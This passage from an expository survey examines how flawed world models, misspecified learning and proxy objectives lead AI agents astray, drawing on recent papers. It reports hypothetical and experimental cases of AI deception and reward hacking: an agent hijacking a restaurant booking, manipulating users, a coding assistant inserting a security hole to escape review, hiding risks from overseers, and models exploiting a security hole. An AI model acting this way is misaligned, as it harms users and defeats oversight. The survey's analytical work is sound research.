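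*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) proves that exploitation is almost always possible in principle. It calls a model exploitable if some policy scores higher than another in the model but lower in the real world. When an agent can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies exactly as the real world does, apart from trivial cases where all policies score the same. This remains true if the agent considers only nearly optimal policies. However, the proof covers only environments with finitely many states and actions. It also counts even a tiny reversal between two almost equal policies, and it does not show that training will find a harmful one.

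The paper also calculates how far ahead an agent can plan without large reversals. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states for any action, and let the reward at each step lie between 0 and 1. A reversal is larger than ε if the model prefers one policy by more than ε while the world favours the other by more than ε. No such reversal can occur if the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps that matter to the agent, is at most

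H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

If ε is 1, the reward for one perfect step, then a model with δ = 1% has a safe horizon of 11 steps. Reducing δ to 0.01% extends the horizon to 101 steps. Planning about ten times as far therefore requires a δ 100 times smaller.

### Remedies and their limits

Short rollouts, in which the agent imagines only a few steps before checking reality again, give errors less time to build up. *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual rewards when its agent learned to swing up a jointed pendulum, and suggests that the short horizon and constant replanning were probably the reason. But an agent that looks only a few steps ahead misses later harm, such as the slow build-up of gas in the boiler example.

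Engineers can also train several models of the same environment, called an ensemble, and treat differences between their predictions as a sign of uncertainty. This exposes errors that vary from model to model. But if none of the models' training data included a duct, they may all predict that spraying is safe.

The planner can then subtract a penalty for uncertainty from each plan's rating. In the storeroom, a penalty of one standard deviation lowers the rating of the best of 100 mixtures from 5.5 to 4.5, below the rating for traps. With 1,000 mixtures, the best still rates about 5.2 after the penalty, so the agent sprays. A larger penalty would prevent this, but it would also rule out good but unfamiliar plans. *HaWMPO* (2026) similarly gives less weight to a robot's imagined runs when they look unreliable. It relies on hand-designed warning signs, such as inconsistent depth, which may not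 catch every kind of error.

Collecting more data from the situations where the model is wrong would fix the cause, but it can be expensive or dangerous. Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy (2026), in *RENEW*, propose asking people to compare two imagined runs and choose the more realistic one. Asking which run does the task better could reward the flaw, because people might prefer a run in which the agent reaches the exit of a maze by passing through a wall.

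Bhamidipaty and colleagues tested the idea on small mazes and puzzles. On 10 × 10 mazes, 1,600 comparisons aimed at the most uncertain parts of the model raised its accuracy from 87.6% to 97.2%. Learning a model from scratch this way took about a million comparisons, which a program supplied in place of people. The method is meant to correct obvious violations of physics. A person watching an imagined boiler room would have no reason to object if the simulator left out an invisible gas.

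### When the model of people is wrong

Many agents also depend on a model of people. Developers rarely write down everything they want from an AI system. Instead, they collect human feedback, train a *reward model* to predict it, and then train the system to score well on the reward model. This works only if the feedback reflects what people want. If every candidate model assumes that approval means satisfaction, but people sometimes approve of things they would reject if they knew more, the model of people is *misspecified*, meaning that none of the candidates matches the world.

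In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), a roboticist working on AI safety at Google DeepMind, explains how this could produce an agent that is very good at pursuing the wrong goal. If you ask an AI system to book a table at a full restaurant, it might hack the booking system and replace someone else's reservation with yours. You see that you have a table and give the system a thumbs up, which you wouldn't have done if you had known about the hack, and it learns that hacking works. It might instead learn to talk you into wanting a different restaurant. If you have an addiction, it might learn to feed the addiction, because advice to quit annoys you at the time.

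These cases are hypothetical, but Dragan also cites an experiment in which researchers knew the correct reward. Training on human feedback made the system look better to its evaluators while its actual performance got worse.

More feedback of the same kind doesn't correct such errors, because they are all biased in the same direction. Planning makes them more serious. Dragan imagines a coding assistant that has learned to get its code changes deployed, when its developers wanted changes that work well. While people review every change, the two goals lead to similar behaviour. If the developers later give the assistant more freedom, its best plan may be to insert a security hole that lets it deploy changes without review. A less capable planner with the same goal might never find that plan.

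A system could do this even if it understood that nobody wants it, because developers train it on the reward model's scores, and its knowledge of what people want need not affect those scores. Dragan agrees that a system clever enough to do this would probably understand. When she began working on the problem, she worried that a robot told to tidy a room might not realise that its owner valued a house of cards, but today's language models know this. A system that knows people would object also has a reason to hide what it is doing, whereas people could correct an honestly mistaken system because it would have no reason to hide.

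Developers could ask the model what people want and train on its answers. Dragan finds this promising, but notes that models could reverse their answer to a moral question when the wording changed slightly. She also recommends that the system stay uncertain about the reward instead of settling on one estimate. If a few emojis earned approval in training, the system should not conclude that hundreds would be better. But uncertainty doesn't help against consistently biased feedback, as in the restaurant case.

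### Adding beliefs and intentions to the world model

An agent could avoid some of these errors by representing what people believe. *Mental World Modeling* (Fei and Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a woman whose mug someone moves to a cabinet while she looks away. A model that tracks only objects predicts that she will look for it in the cabinet. It would also need to track her beliefs to predict that she will look where she left it.

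The MENTIS system splits the state into a physical part and a mental part, which includes people's beliefs, goals, emotions and social norms. It uses an existing language model without further training. From a scene, it infers what the person in question can see and knows, then predicts how each possible action would change both parts of the state. It scores these outcomes to predict what the person will do.

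Fei and Zhao tested eight language models on 448 short scenarios in text, images or video, each with six possible next actions. The table gives their average scores, out of 100, for picking the right action.

| Method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Answering directly | 63.3 |
| Reasoning step by step first | 74.6 |
| Majority vote over six reasoned answers | 77.9 |
| MENTIS without the mental part | 75.8 |
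| Full MENTIS | 87.9 |
| Humans | 98.5 |

MENTIS scored 10 points higher than the majority vote, which is the fairest comparison because it also uses extra computation. Without the mental part, MENTIS did no better than the vote, so the extra structure alone does not explain its advantage. Removing the physical part hurt even more, lowering the score to 71.4. For the strongest model, replacing the predicted effects of actions with the correct ones raised the score from 90.7 to 94.2, the largest gain from correcting any one stage. Much of the remaining error therefore comes from mispredicting what an action will change.

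*Embodied AI Agents* (2025) had already proposed mental world models to help agents anticipate users' goals and intentions. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed more than 100 studies and found that most tests use static text, whereas a real assistant has to update its view of people as it interacts with them. Fei and Zhao's test adds images and video, but it also uses fixed scenarios and supplies the possible actions.

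Their experiment measures how well a system predicts people's choices, not whether an agent that uses those predictions causes less harm. Such an agent might cause less harm in some cases. A robot that moves a misplaced medicine bottle could predict that the bottle's owner will look in the old place, and tell her where it is. In the restaurant case, an agent with a better model of people could recognise that the user's approval rests on a false belief. But the same knowledge helps an agent deceive. In one of Fei and Zhao's illustrations, Alice has hidden a present in a closet and sends Bob to search the kitchen, a plan that works only because she knows what he believes. An agent seeking a thumbs up for its stolen reservation could use the same kind of model to predict which users would not ask how it got the table.

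## Why experience can leave the gap in place

An agent that learns from experience may never discover the gaps in its causal model, for two reasons. The true explanation can be missing from the set of explanations the agent considers, and the agent's own choices can keep it from seeing the evidence that would reveal the gap. Statisticians and economists studied both problems decades before anyone applied their results to AI agents.

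### Settling on the best wrong answer

A Bayesian learner starts with a set of candidate models and gives each one a probability. After each observation, it multiplies each candidate's probability by the probability of that observation under the candidate, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. This shifts probability toward the candidates that predict well, but a model outside the set receives none, however strong the evidence for it.

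If one candidate matches the world, and the observations can distinguish it from the others, the learner comes to believe it. In a misspecified model no candidate matches, and what the learner ends up believing depends on how badly each one fits. The standard measure of misfit is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. If an outcome y has true probability Q(y), and the candidate θ gives it probability Qθ(y), then

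KL(Q ‖ Qθ) = Σ Q(y) × log[Q(y) / Qθ(y)], where the sum runs over all possible outcomes.

To calculate the divergence, we take the logarithm of the ratio of each outcome's true probability to its probability under the candidate, then average these logarithms, weighting each by the outcome's true probability. The divergence is zero only if the candidate matches the truth exactly. It grows without limit as the candidate's probability for something that does happen approaches zero.

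In 1966 the statistician Robert Berk proved that a Bayesian learner's belief settles on the candidates with the smallest divergence, even when every candidate is wrong. *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (Esponda and Pouzo, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that lands heads half the time. The learner considers only four values for the chance of heads. The last column below assumes the learner starts by giving each value a probability of 25%.

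| Assumed chance of heads | KL divergence from the truth | Probability after 50 heads in 100 tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.144 | 0.0004% |
| 0.3 | 0.087 | 0.13% |
| 0.6 | 0.020 | 99.87% |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | Practically 0 |

After 100 tosses the learner is almost certain that the value is 0.6, which is wrong, and further tosses will make it more certain. Its confidence reflects only how much better 0.6 fits the tosses than the other three values do.

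Suppose a learner tossing a fair coin considers only two values for the probability of heads, 0.25 and 0.75. Both fit equally badly. Each head triples the odds in favour of 0.75, and each tail reverses one such tripling, so ten more heads than tails give odds of about 59,000 to 1 in favour of 0.75. In 100 tosses, chance alone gives one side a lead of ten or more 37% of the time. In an endless run the lead keeps changing sides, and the learner keeps swinging between near-certainty in each of the two wrong values.

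Other learning methods have the same weakness. Maximum likelihood picks the candidate that makes the data most probable. Esponda and Pouzo cite White, who showed in 1982 that this method also approaches the candidate with the smallest divergence. Language models learn to predict text in much the same way. Their sets of candidates are far larger than the set of four values for a coin, so it is harder to tell what they leave out.

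### When the agent's actions decide what it sees

A planning agent's beliefs guide its actions, which help determine what data it gets, whereas a learner's beliefs about a coin don't affect how the coin lands.

Suppose the storeroom agent thinks there is a 10% chance that a duct exists. The expected harm from spraying is then 0.1 × 20 = 2, so the agent rates spray at 7 and traps at 5, and it sprays. Afterwards it counts the dead insects. The count does not depend on whether there is a duct, so the agent's estimate stays at 10% no matter how many times it sprays. It would switch to traps if its estimate rose above 20%, but it never sees the sleeper or anything else that would change the estimate.

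This agent is in a *self-confirming equilibrium*, a concept the economists Fudenberg and Levine developed in 1993. Its actions are the best ones given its beliefs, and its beliefs agree with everything it observes but can be wrong about what it does not observe. In the usual examples, the agent does not observe what would have happened if it had acted differently. An agent that wrongly thinks traps catch almost nothing never sets one, so it never learns how much they catch.

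A self-confirming equilibrium does not require a misspecified model. The storeroom agent had the true explanation among its candidates all along. The *Berk-Nash equilibrium*, which Esponda and Pouzo introduced in 2016, covers agents that do not. Behaviour is in Berk-Nash equilibrium if it meets two conditions. Every action the agent takes is optimal given its belief, and its belief includes only the candidates that best fit the data this behaviour produces. If σ(a) is the share of the time the agent takes action a, the best-fitting candidates are those that minimise

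Σ σ(a) × KL(Q(· | a) ‖ Qθ(· | a)), where the sum runs over the actions.

Suppose a storeroom agent receives reports on the sleeper's health, but all its candidate models treat illness in the next room as unrelated to pest control. It always sprays, and the sleeper falls ill 20% of the time. The agent concludes that the sleeper is sickly and would fall ill that often anyway. It therefore subtracts 20 from the value of both options, rates spray at −11 and traps at −15, and keeps spraying.

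Even a good experiment would not help this agent. Suppose its operator makes it use traps on every other occasion. The sleeper falls ill after 20% of sprayings and never after traps, which any person reading the log would notice. But the agent can represent only a single rate of illness for both methods, and the rate that fits best is 10%. It scores spray at −1 and traps at −5, so it still prefers spray. Seeing the sleeper would soon correct the agent that gave the duct a 10% chance, but the agent with the misspecified model already has the evidence and needs a new hypothesis.

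A wrong explanation can also lead to actions that make the explanation worse. Esponda and Pouzo describe an example that Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack analysed in 2018, in which a person overestimates their own ability. Suppose a worker's average output is (ability + e) × r, where e is effort and r is the return to effort. The worker's average payoff is this output minus e²/2, so the best effort is r. The worker's true ability is 1 and r is 2, but the worker is certain that their ability is 2.

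At an effort of 2, output averages (1 + 2) × 2 = 6. The worker explains this as (2 + 2) × 1.5, concludes that r is 1.5, and cuts effort to 1.5. Output falls to 5, and the worker lowers the estimate of r to about 1.43. As this repeats, the worker moves further from the best choice despite learning from accurate data at every step, and effort and the estimate of r both end up at about 1.41.

Behaviour can also fail to settle. In another of their examples, a firm chooses between a price of 2, at which it sells 34 units on average, and a price of 10, at which it sells 2. None of the demand curves it considers fits both figures. The sales data from either price make the other look better, so the firm keeps switching.

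An agent that values information for its future use can also get stuck. If its best-fitting candidate models all agree about the actions it already takes, it expects to learn nothing more from those actions. But the theory assumes the agent never questions its set of candidates. Esponda and Pouzo acknowledge that many real agents know their models are approximations, and mention newer research on how such agents choose and revise their models. A language-model agent reading the sleeper's health reports could think of a duct, just as a person could.

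### Sycophancy, hallucination and deception as traps

In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) apply this theory to three failures of language models: sycophancy, in which a model agrees with users even when they are wrong; hallucination, in which it confidently states falsehoods; and strategic deception. They argue that these failures are rational responses to a misspecified world model and that better rewards alone may not remove them.

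In their model of sycophancy, an agent gives either a sycophantic or an honest answer, and a user or reward model approves or disapproves. The true chance of approval is p_S for a sycophantic answer and p_H for an honest one. Each of the agent's candidate models has only one parameter, θ, and gives a sycophantic answer a chance θ of approval and an honest answer a chance 1 − θ. These chances add up to 1, so the agent cannot represent a user who usually approves of both kinds of answer, or of neither.

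Under these candidates, approval of a sycophantic answer and disapproval of an honest one both have probability θ. To the agent they are like heads of the same coin, and the best-fitting θ is the share of heads in its experience. If it gives sycophantic answers a share π of the time, that share is

θ* = π × p_S + (1 − π) × (1 − p_H).

The agent prefers sycophancy if θ* is above 0.5 and honesty if it is below. Suppose users approve of 60% of sycophantic answers and 90% of honest ones. An agent that has always been sycophantic finds θ* = 0.6, infers that users would approve of only 40% of honest answers, and stays sycophantic. An agent that has always been honest finds θ* = 0.1 and stays honest. θ* equals 0.5 at π = 0.8, so the agent prefers sycophancy only if more than 80% of its answers have been sycophantic.

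When both approval rates are below 50%, an agent that consistently gives either kind of answer will switch to the other. If users approve of 20% of sycophantic answers and 40% of honest ones, an always-honest agent finds θ* = 0.6 and switches to sycophancy. An always-sycophantic agent finds θ* = 0.2 and switches back. Xu and colleagues therefore also use a broader concept, Berk-Nash rationalizability, which includes actions that persist as part of a cycle.

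| Which answers win approval more than half the time | Agent with the one-parameter model | Agent with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Only sycophantic ones | Sycophantic | Sycophantic |
| Only honest ones | Honest | Honest |
| Both | Either habit can persist | Whichever wins more approval |
| Neither | Switches back and forth | Whichever wins more approval |

The last column weakens the argument. Xu and colleagues motivate their model by saying that preference data often favour agreement over correct answers. But if sycophancy does win more approval, an agent with a perfectly accurate model of its users is sycophantic too, and the fault lies in what the training rewards. A misspecified model can even help. If users approve of 90% of sycophantic answers and 60% of honest ones, an agent with a correct model is sycophantic, while an honest agent with the one-parameter model can stay honest.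 The flawed model does damage only if honesty wins more approval and both approval rates are above 50% or both are below it. If we count every combination of rates equally, that is half of the cases in which honesty wins more approval.

They explain hallucination with the same mathematics, replacing the sycophantic answer with a fluent falsehood. In this version, the agent's candidate models do not distinguish fluency from accuracy.

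A separate model covers deception. The agent can report honestly for a sure 10 points, or exploit a security hole for 100 points if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of getting caught is below (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 45%. Suppose the true chance is 80%, but the agent considers only values from 0 to 10%. However often it gets caught, its best-fitting estimate is 10%, which makes exploiting appear to be worth 80 points on average. The agent therefore keeps exploiting, though the true average is −60.

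If the candidates run from 90% to 100%, the agent is always honest. If they run from 10% to 60%, an agent that exploits the hole concludes that the chance is at least 60% and stops. An agent with the same candidates that stays honest gets no evidence about the risk. If it came to believe that the chance was 10%, its experience would not contradict that belief until it exploited the hole.

### How much the experiments support

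Xu and colleagues tested these predictions in more than 30,000 runs on six language models: Qwen2.5-72B, Qwen3-235B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and GPT-5 Nano. The models' weights stayed fixed, and "learning" meant that each prompt listed the last ten actions and their rewards.

In the sycophancy experiment, a user stated something false, such as that the earth is flat, and the model either agreed or corrected them. The researchers prompted it to maximise a "User Satisfaction Score" and to check the history for what had earned rewards. They tried 100 combinations of reward rates for sycophancy (p_S) and honesty (p_H), running each combination ten times for 50 steps. When only one behaviour was rewarded more than half the time, the models almost always chose it by the end. When both rates were high or both were low, the results varied widely, and the models switched between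 behaviours most often when both were low.

This pattern fits the theory, but simpler explanations also fit it. The variation comes from pooling many combinations of approval rates. Honesty is approved more often in some combinations and sycophancy in others, so a learner with a correct model would also end up honest in some and sycophantic in others. The switching could come from a crude rule of repeating an action after a reward and switching after a failure. If both actions fail 80% of the time, that rule switches 80% of the time. Xu and colleagues write that their results "definitively" rule out standard equilibrium models, but the standard prediction assumes an agent that already knows the approval rates, and the tested models had ten noisy observations. A fairer test would compare them with a learner that has a correct model and the same ten observations.

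Agreeing with the user also sometimes followed the prompt correctly. The experiment measured the models' choices and did not test whether they really place honesty and agreement on a single scale.

The deception experiment used the payoffs above and varied the true chance of getting caught from 0 to 100%. Three system prompts gave the models different beliefs. Models with the "overconfident" prompt exploited the hole almost every time, even when they got caught every time. Models with the "pessimistic" prompt almost never exploited it, even when there was no risk. The third prompt told the model to estimate the risk from its experience but keep the estimate between 10% and 60%. Those models exploited the hole less often as the risk rose, but many still did so sometimes when it was above 45%.

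The prompts supplied much of what the experiment was supposed to demonstrate. The overconfident prompt told the model that it believed the risk was below 10% and would "rarely update this belief, even after failures". A model that keeps exploiting after ten failures is following that instruction. The pessimistic prompt also told the model that safety was its highest priority, which changes its goals as well as its beliefs. The results show that an operator's instruction can outweigh plain evidence in the same prompt, but not that training gives models fixed beliefs of this kind, or that the failures are "structural necessities", as the paper's abstract calls them.

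Xu and colleagues use the deception results to propose "Subjective Model Engineering", in which developers would shape an agent's possible beliefs so that it could never consider an unsafe action worthwhile. They suggest three ways to do this. Developers could add a separate risk-assessment module that cannot output a risk below a fixed floor, or include many more examples of failure and caution in the training data. Researchers could also find the circuits in a network that represent the chance of detection and disable its capacity for optimism.

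A floor on perceived risk prevents exploits only if their payoff is small enough. With the payoffs in the experiment, an agent that can never estimate the risk at less than 90% stays honest. But if a successful exploit were worth more than 1,000 points instead of 100, the same agent would exploit the hole. The floor also makes the agent overestimate the risk of safe actions, so it would refuse some of them. And developers can set a floor only for a risk they have thought of, so they could not have made the storeroom agent pessimistic about the duct without first suspecting that there was one.

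### Why competent agents need accurate models

Several theorems give grounds for more optimism because they tie competence in varied conditions to an accurate model. A serious gap should therefore show up as poor performance somewhere. The idea goes back to the "good regulator theorem" of 1970, which people often take to mean that every good controller of a system must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt (2024) point out in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that the theorem proves much less, since a controller that takes the same action in every situation can satisfy it.

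Richens and Everitt consider an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables affect one another. They then intervene on the environment, for example by fixing a variable or adding noise to it. The agent knows what has changed but cannot retrain. Its *regret* is the expected utility it loses compared with the best possible decision. They prove that if the agent has zero regret under every intervention and every random mixture of interventions, its decisions reveal the complete causal structure of the variables that affect its utility, except in a few finely balanced environments. If its regret is small but not zero, its decisions reveal an approximate structure that may omit weak links.

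The proof works by finding the mixtures at which the agent changes its decision. Suppose we want to know what a doctor believes about a treatment. We describe a ward where a share q of the patients had the disease and received the treatment, and the rest are untreated and certainly still ill. The doctor guesses whether a randomly chosen patient is ill. If q is small, the best guess is "ill", and as q rises it may change to "well". A doctor who switches at q = 62.5% must think that half the ward is ill at that point. The untreated patients make up 37.5% of the ward, so the other 12.5% must be treated patients who are still ill. Dividing 12.5 by 62.5 gives 20%, the share of treated patients the doctor expects to remain ill.

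This theorem covers only decisions that do not affect the environment, such as a diagnosis, which leaves the disease unchanged. It does not cover decisions like spraying, which changes the air. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the result in 2025 to sequences of decisions, including decisions that affect the environment.

*General agents contain world models* deals with actions directly. The proof of its main result, described in the first section, assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that the agent sees them fully, that the rules never change, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the agent achieves every goal of at most n steps with a probability at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

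The proof again looks for a switch. The agent must repeatedly return to a state s, take action a there, and count how often the result is s′. It may commit itself to either of two goals: that s′ will follow at most r times in the n attempts, or that it will follow more than r times. Its first action shows which goal it has chosen. If it switches between them at about r = 20 when n is 100, its behaviour implies a probability of about 20%. If P is the true probability, the error in the recovered value is at most

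√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

For P = 20%, n = 101 and δ = 10%, the error is at most 6 percentage points. For an outcome with P = 0.1%, the limit is about 0.5 percentage points, nearly five times the outcome's probability. An agent could therefore meet the theorem's standard while treating a one-in-a-thousand accident as impossible. The paper also proves that an agent that pursues only immediate results needs no world model.

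An agent that always fails at even one goal does not meet this standard, so the researchers tested agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, but the researchers could still recover a fairly accurate model from the behaviour of agents that did well on average.

In *What Capable Agents Must Know*, Nayebi (2026) turns this observation into a theorem. The new results require good performance only on average over a specified set of tasks, and they allow the agent to act partly at random and to see only part of its surroundings. Each task is in effect a bet on whether some outcome will follow a series of actions. If the outcome has probability p above 50% and the agent bets wrongly a fraction w of the time, it falls short of the best possible success rate by a fraction w × (2p − 1)/p. For p = 80%, a shortfall of 5% means the agent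 makes the wrong bet less than 7% of the time. For p = 51%, it could make the wrong bet every time and fall short by only about 4%.

By the same reasoning, an agent must remember past observations that affect which bet is correct. Suppose two rooms look identical now, but the agent once saw a duct in one of them. If the correct bet differs between the rooms, an agent that has forgotten the duct will lose at least one of the bets more often than necessary.

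Nayebi also shows that a yes-or-no bet reveals only whether an agent puts the probability above or below 50%. An agent that knows spraying harms the sleeper 20% of the time and an agent that thinks it never does will both bet on "no harm", although the first should set traps and the second should spray. To tell them apart, a tester has to offer bets at several odds. Even perfect performance on all these tasks does not establish what would have happened to the same person under a different action.

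### Links that matter only to bystanders

None of this guarantees that an agent will learn about the sleeper. Richens and Everitt recover only the variables that affect the agent's utility. If the agent's score depends only on the insects, the sleeper's health is not one of those variables, so the agent can have zero regret under every change to the environment without representing the sleeper at all.

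If the agent's utility does include the sleeper, the theorem applies only to an agent that already performs well by that standard. The agent that keeps spraying does not, since it gets −11 each time when it could get 5. The theorem implies that such an agent must have a gap or some other fault, but not that experience will correct it, so the theorems are compatible with the traps. Richens and Everitt note that an agent cannot learn a causal model if its training data do not determine one.

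*General agents contain world models* comes closer to covering bystanders, because it allows goals about any part of the environment's state. An agent that could reliably achieve goals about the sleeper's health, such as keeping the sleeper well through 50 sprayings, would have to know the risk. But nobody trains or tests a pest-control agent on such goals. The proof also assumes that the agent sees the full state, and this agent can't see the sleeper. Finally, the proof assumes that every state can be reached from every other, which rules out irreversible harm. If spraying can kill the sleeper, no series of actions leads back to a state in which the sleeper is alive, so the trials the proof relies on can't be repeated.

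Nayebi (2026), *Towards a Science of Capable Autonomous Agents & Provable Safety*, says that the results depend on the tasks. No theorem of this kind can show that an agent must make distinctions that its goals never test. In Nayebi's example, a thermostat keeps a room warm by comparing the temperature with a set point, and doesn't need to predict anything.

An agent can gain some knowledge about bystanders as a by-product of other tasks. If insects keep returning through the duct, an agent that clears them well over many weeks has to learn that the duct exists, though not who sleeps at the other end. Language models learn from text about poisonings, ventilation and sleeping people, so they probably know many links that they could not learn from a pest-control score. But the theorems establish only that a capable agent's behaviour contains the information needed to build a world model, not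 that the agent uses that information when it plans.

Developers can use this dependence on tasks to test what an agent knows. If they score the agent on what happens in the next room, and the best choice depends on whether the risk there is 20% or zero, good performance is evidence that it knows about the duct. This works for any link that someone has thought to test.

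## Outcomes that carry no moral weight

The storeroom agent sprays if it has never heard of the duct, and it also sprays if it knows about the duct and gives the sleeper no weight. Many agents will fall somewhere in between. Let q be the agent's credence that the duct connects the two rooms, meaning the probability it assigns to this. Let w be the weight it gives the sleeper, from 0 (the sleeper counts for nothing) to 1 (the harm counts in full). If the duct does connect the rooms, spraying causes an expected harm of 20. The agent therefore rates spray at

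9 − 20qw

and traps at 5, so it sprays whenever qw is below 0.2.

### What a choice reveals

The choice depends only on the product qw. An agent with q = 0.1 and w = 1 doubts that the rooms are connected but cares fully about the sleeper. An agent with q = 1 and w = 0.1 is certain that they are connected but hardly cares about the sleeper. Both rate spray at 7. An observer who offered them better and better traps would see both switch at the same point, and would learn only that qw is 0.1.

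Engineers who misread the product may repair the wrong thing. Suppose they see the first agent spraying, conclude that it undervalues people, and make it count harm to anyone at three times the proper value. It now rates spray at 9 − (20 × 0.1 × 3) = 3 and sets traps. But in another building, where it knows the risk is only 3%, it rates spray at 9 − (3 × 3) = 0 and sets traps again, although spray is really worth 6 there.

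Economists have the same problem when they try to infer people's beliefs and goals from their choices. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two ways to address it. If researchers can assume they know people's goals, they can infer their beliefs. One study did this with professional tennis players. A server presumably wants to win, so where they serve shows how they think each direction affects their chances. Researchers can instead assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities and infer the rewards, but then they must already know the reward for one action in each state.

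The same is true of AI agents. Planning derives behaviour from a world model and a goal. Inverse reinforcement learning derives a goal from behaviour and a world model. The algorithm in *General agents contain world models* derives a world model from behaviour and a goal. Someone who watches the agent spray knows only its behaviour, so they can't use these methods to infer its goal or its world model without already knowing the other.

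Even these methods assume something about how the agent plans. A planner that always picks its worst-rated option, but has its ratings reversed, behaves exactly like one that picks its best-rated option under the original ratings. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) shows that nobody can work out a person's goals from behaviour without some assumption about how rationally that person plans. Watching the person do more tasks does not necessarily help.

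Experiments can separate beliefs from goals, and AI developers can run them more easily than economists can. Showing the agent the building plan sets q to 1, and its choice then depends on w alone. If it still sprays, w is below 0.2. The developers could also pay the agent for an accurate forecast of the sleeper's health. Even an agent that gives the sleeper no weight would want the payment, so its forecast would reveal q. (The payment has to be small, or the agent might make the sleeper ill to prove its forecast right.)

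The simplest test for a language-model agent is to ask it what spraying will do to people nearby. If it mentions no danger, it probably has a causal gap. If it describes the 20% risk and sprays anyway, it has a moral gap. The test works only if the agent answers truthfully, and an agent that knows people would object has a reason to hide the risk.

### How much an omission can cost

An agent with only two options can do limited damage by ignoring the sleeper, but one with many options and scarce resources can keep taking resources from whatever it gives no weight to. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) shows when this makes people worse off.

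They describe the world by a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person always prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The agent's objective, which they call a proxy, counts only some of the attributes. The agent keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as it can go.

Suppose the agent divides 10 units of electricity between cooling the goods in the storeroom (x) and heating the sleeper's room (y). The true utility is ln x + ln y, so the first units in each place matter most. The agent counts only x.

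| Cooling (x) | Heating (y) | What the agent counts | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 3.2 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 9.9 | About 0 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 9.999 | −4.6 |

The agent predicts the effects of its actions perfectly, so this is not a case of the optimizer's curse. Its last step increases the goods by less than a tenth of a unit and lowers true utility by 4.6. As the heating approaches zero, true utility falls without limit.

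Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if such an agent settles into a final state, every attribute it does not count is at its minimum. Otherwise, the agent could improve its score by lowering one of those attributes further and using the freed resources to raise one it does count.

Their main theorem covers how bad this is for the person. Pick any level of true utility, however low. If at least one of the omitted attributes can fall far enough, the agent eventually pushes true utility down to that level, whichever attributes the proxy includes. The theorem requires that, for every level of utility, the set of possible states at or above that level is compact, which here means closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing any attribute far enough in either direction must make the state either impossible or undesirable. (The electricity example fits exactly if we take ln x and ln y as the two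 attributes, because both can fall without limit.)

Several changes to these conditions would prevent the disaster. One is to guarantee a minimum level of the omitted attribute. If a thermostat outside the agent's control guarantees the sleeper 1 unit of heating, the worst outcome the agent can cause is (9, 1), with a true utility of 2.2. The disaster would also be prevented if the person were willing to trade the attributes at a constant rate. If true utility were x + y, moving all the electricity to the storeroom would not reduce it.

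The agent might also be unable to increase its objective much. If it starts at (3, 7) and can move only two units, it ends at (5, 5) and raises true utility from 3.0 to 3.2. Early success can therefore be misleading. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example, a system that recommends content counts only advertising revenue and engagement quality. It improves outcomes at first, then makes them worse as it sacrifices content diversity and community well-being.

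Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse two remedies. The first is to make the agent hold every omitted attribute constant. If the agent may not touch the sleeper's heating, any gain in x is a real gain. But the designers have to protect attributes they may not have thought of, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect this to be hard to do reliably.

The second remedy is to keep updating the objective. At (8, 2), an extra unit of heating is worth more than an extra unit of cooling, so the person should tell the agent to count heating, then stop the agent at (5, 5). Updating is certain to help only if the agent wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. If the agent might destroy resources for a tiny gain, the only guaranteed way to avoid a loss is to switch it off immediately. In theory, combining the two remedies leads to the best possible state.

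Including every attribute would not remove the danger. Neth (2026) objects in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the theorem considers too narrow a range of proxies, since an objective can include everything a person values and still be too simple. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) examines agents that count every attribute but trade them off at the wrong rates. For example, a restaurant agent whose objective counts both the number of meals and customer satisfaction could still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

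The damage from a wrong weight depends on which trade-offs are available. An agent that gives the sleeper half the proper weight maximises ln x + 0.5 ln y and chooses about (6.7, 3.3), which lowers true utility only from 3.2 to 3.1. With a tenth of the proper weight, true utility is 2.1, and with a hundredth it is about 0. Even a small weight keeps the sleeper's heating above zero in this example, because the agent's own utility falls without limit as the heating approaches zero. In the original storeroom, no compromise between spray and traps is possible, so a weight of 0.19 protects the sleeper no better than a weight of 0.

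An agent can also agree with people about nearly every state and still be wrong about the one that matters. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an agent controls two railway switches, and people rate the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 is a crash. An agent that agrees about the first three but rates the crash at 1 will cause the crash. They show that such objectives exist and pass certain tests, but not that training is likely to produce them.

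Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a better world model makes a flawed objective more dangerous. They consider an agent that knows its environment and picks the best plan for a fixed objective that rates only outcomes. Under their conditions, designers would need to supply an impractically large amount of information about people's preferences to make the objective safe. Random or simple behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing great damage takes competence. A coding agent that made random changes to a power grid's software would struggle to get any of them accepted. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids catastrophe and produces something valuable, much as the agent that could move only two units did some good.

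### Harm compared with what would have happened

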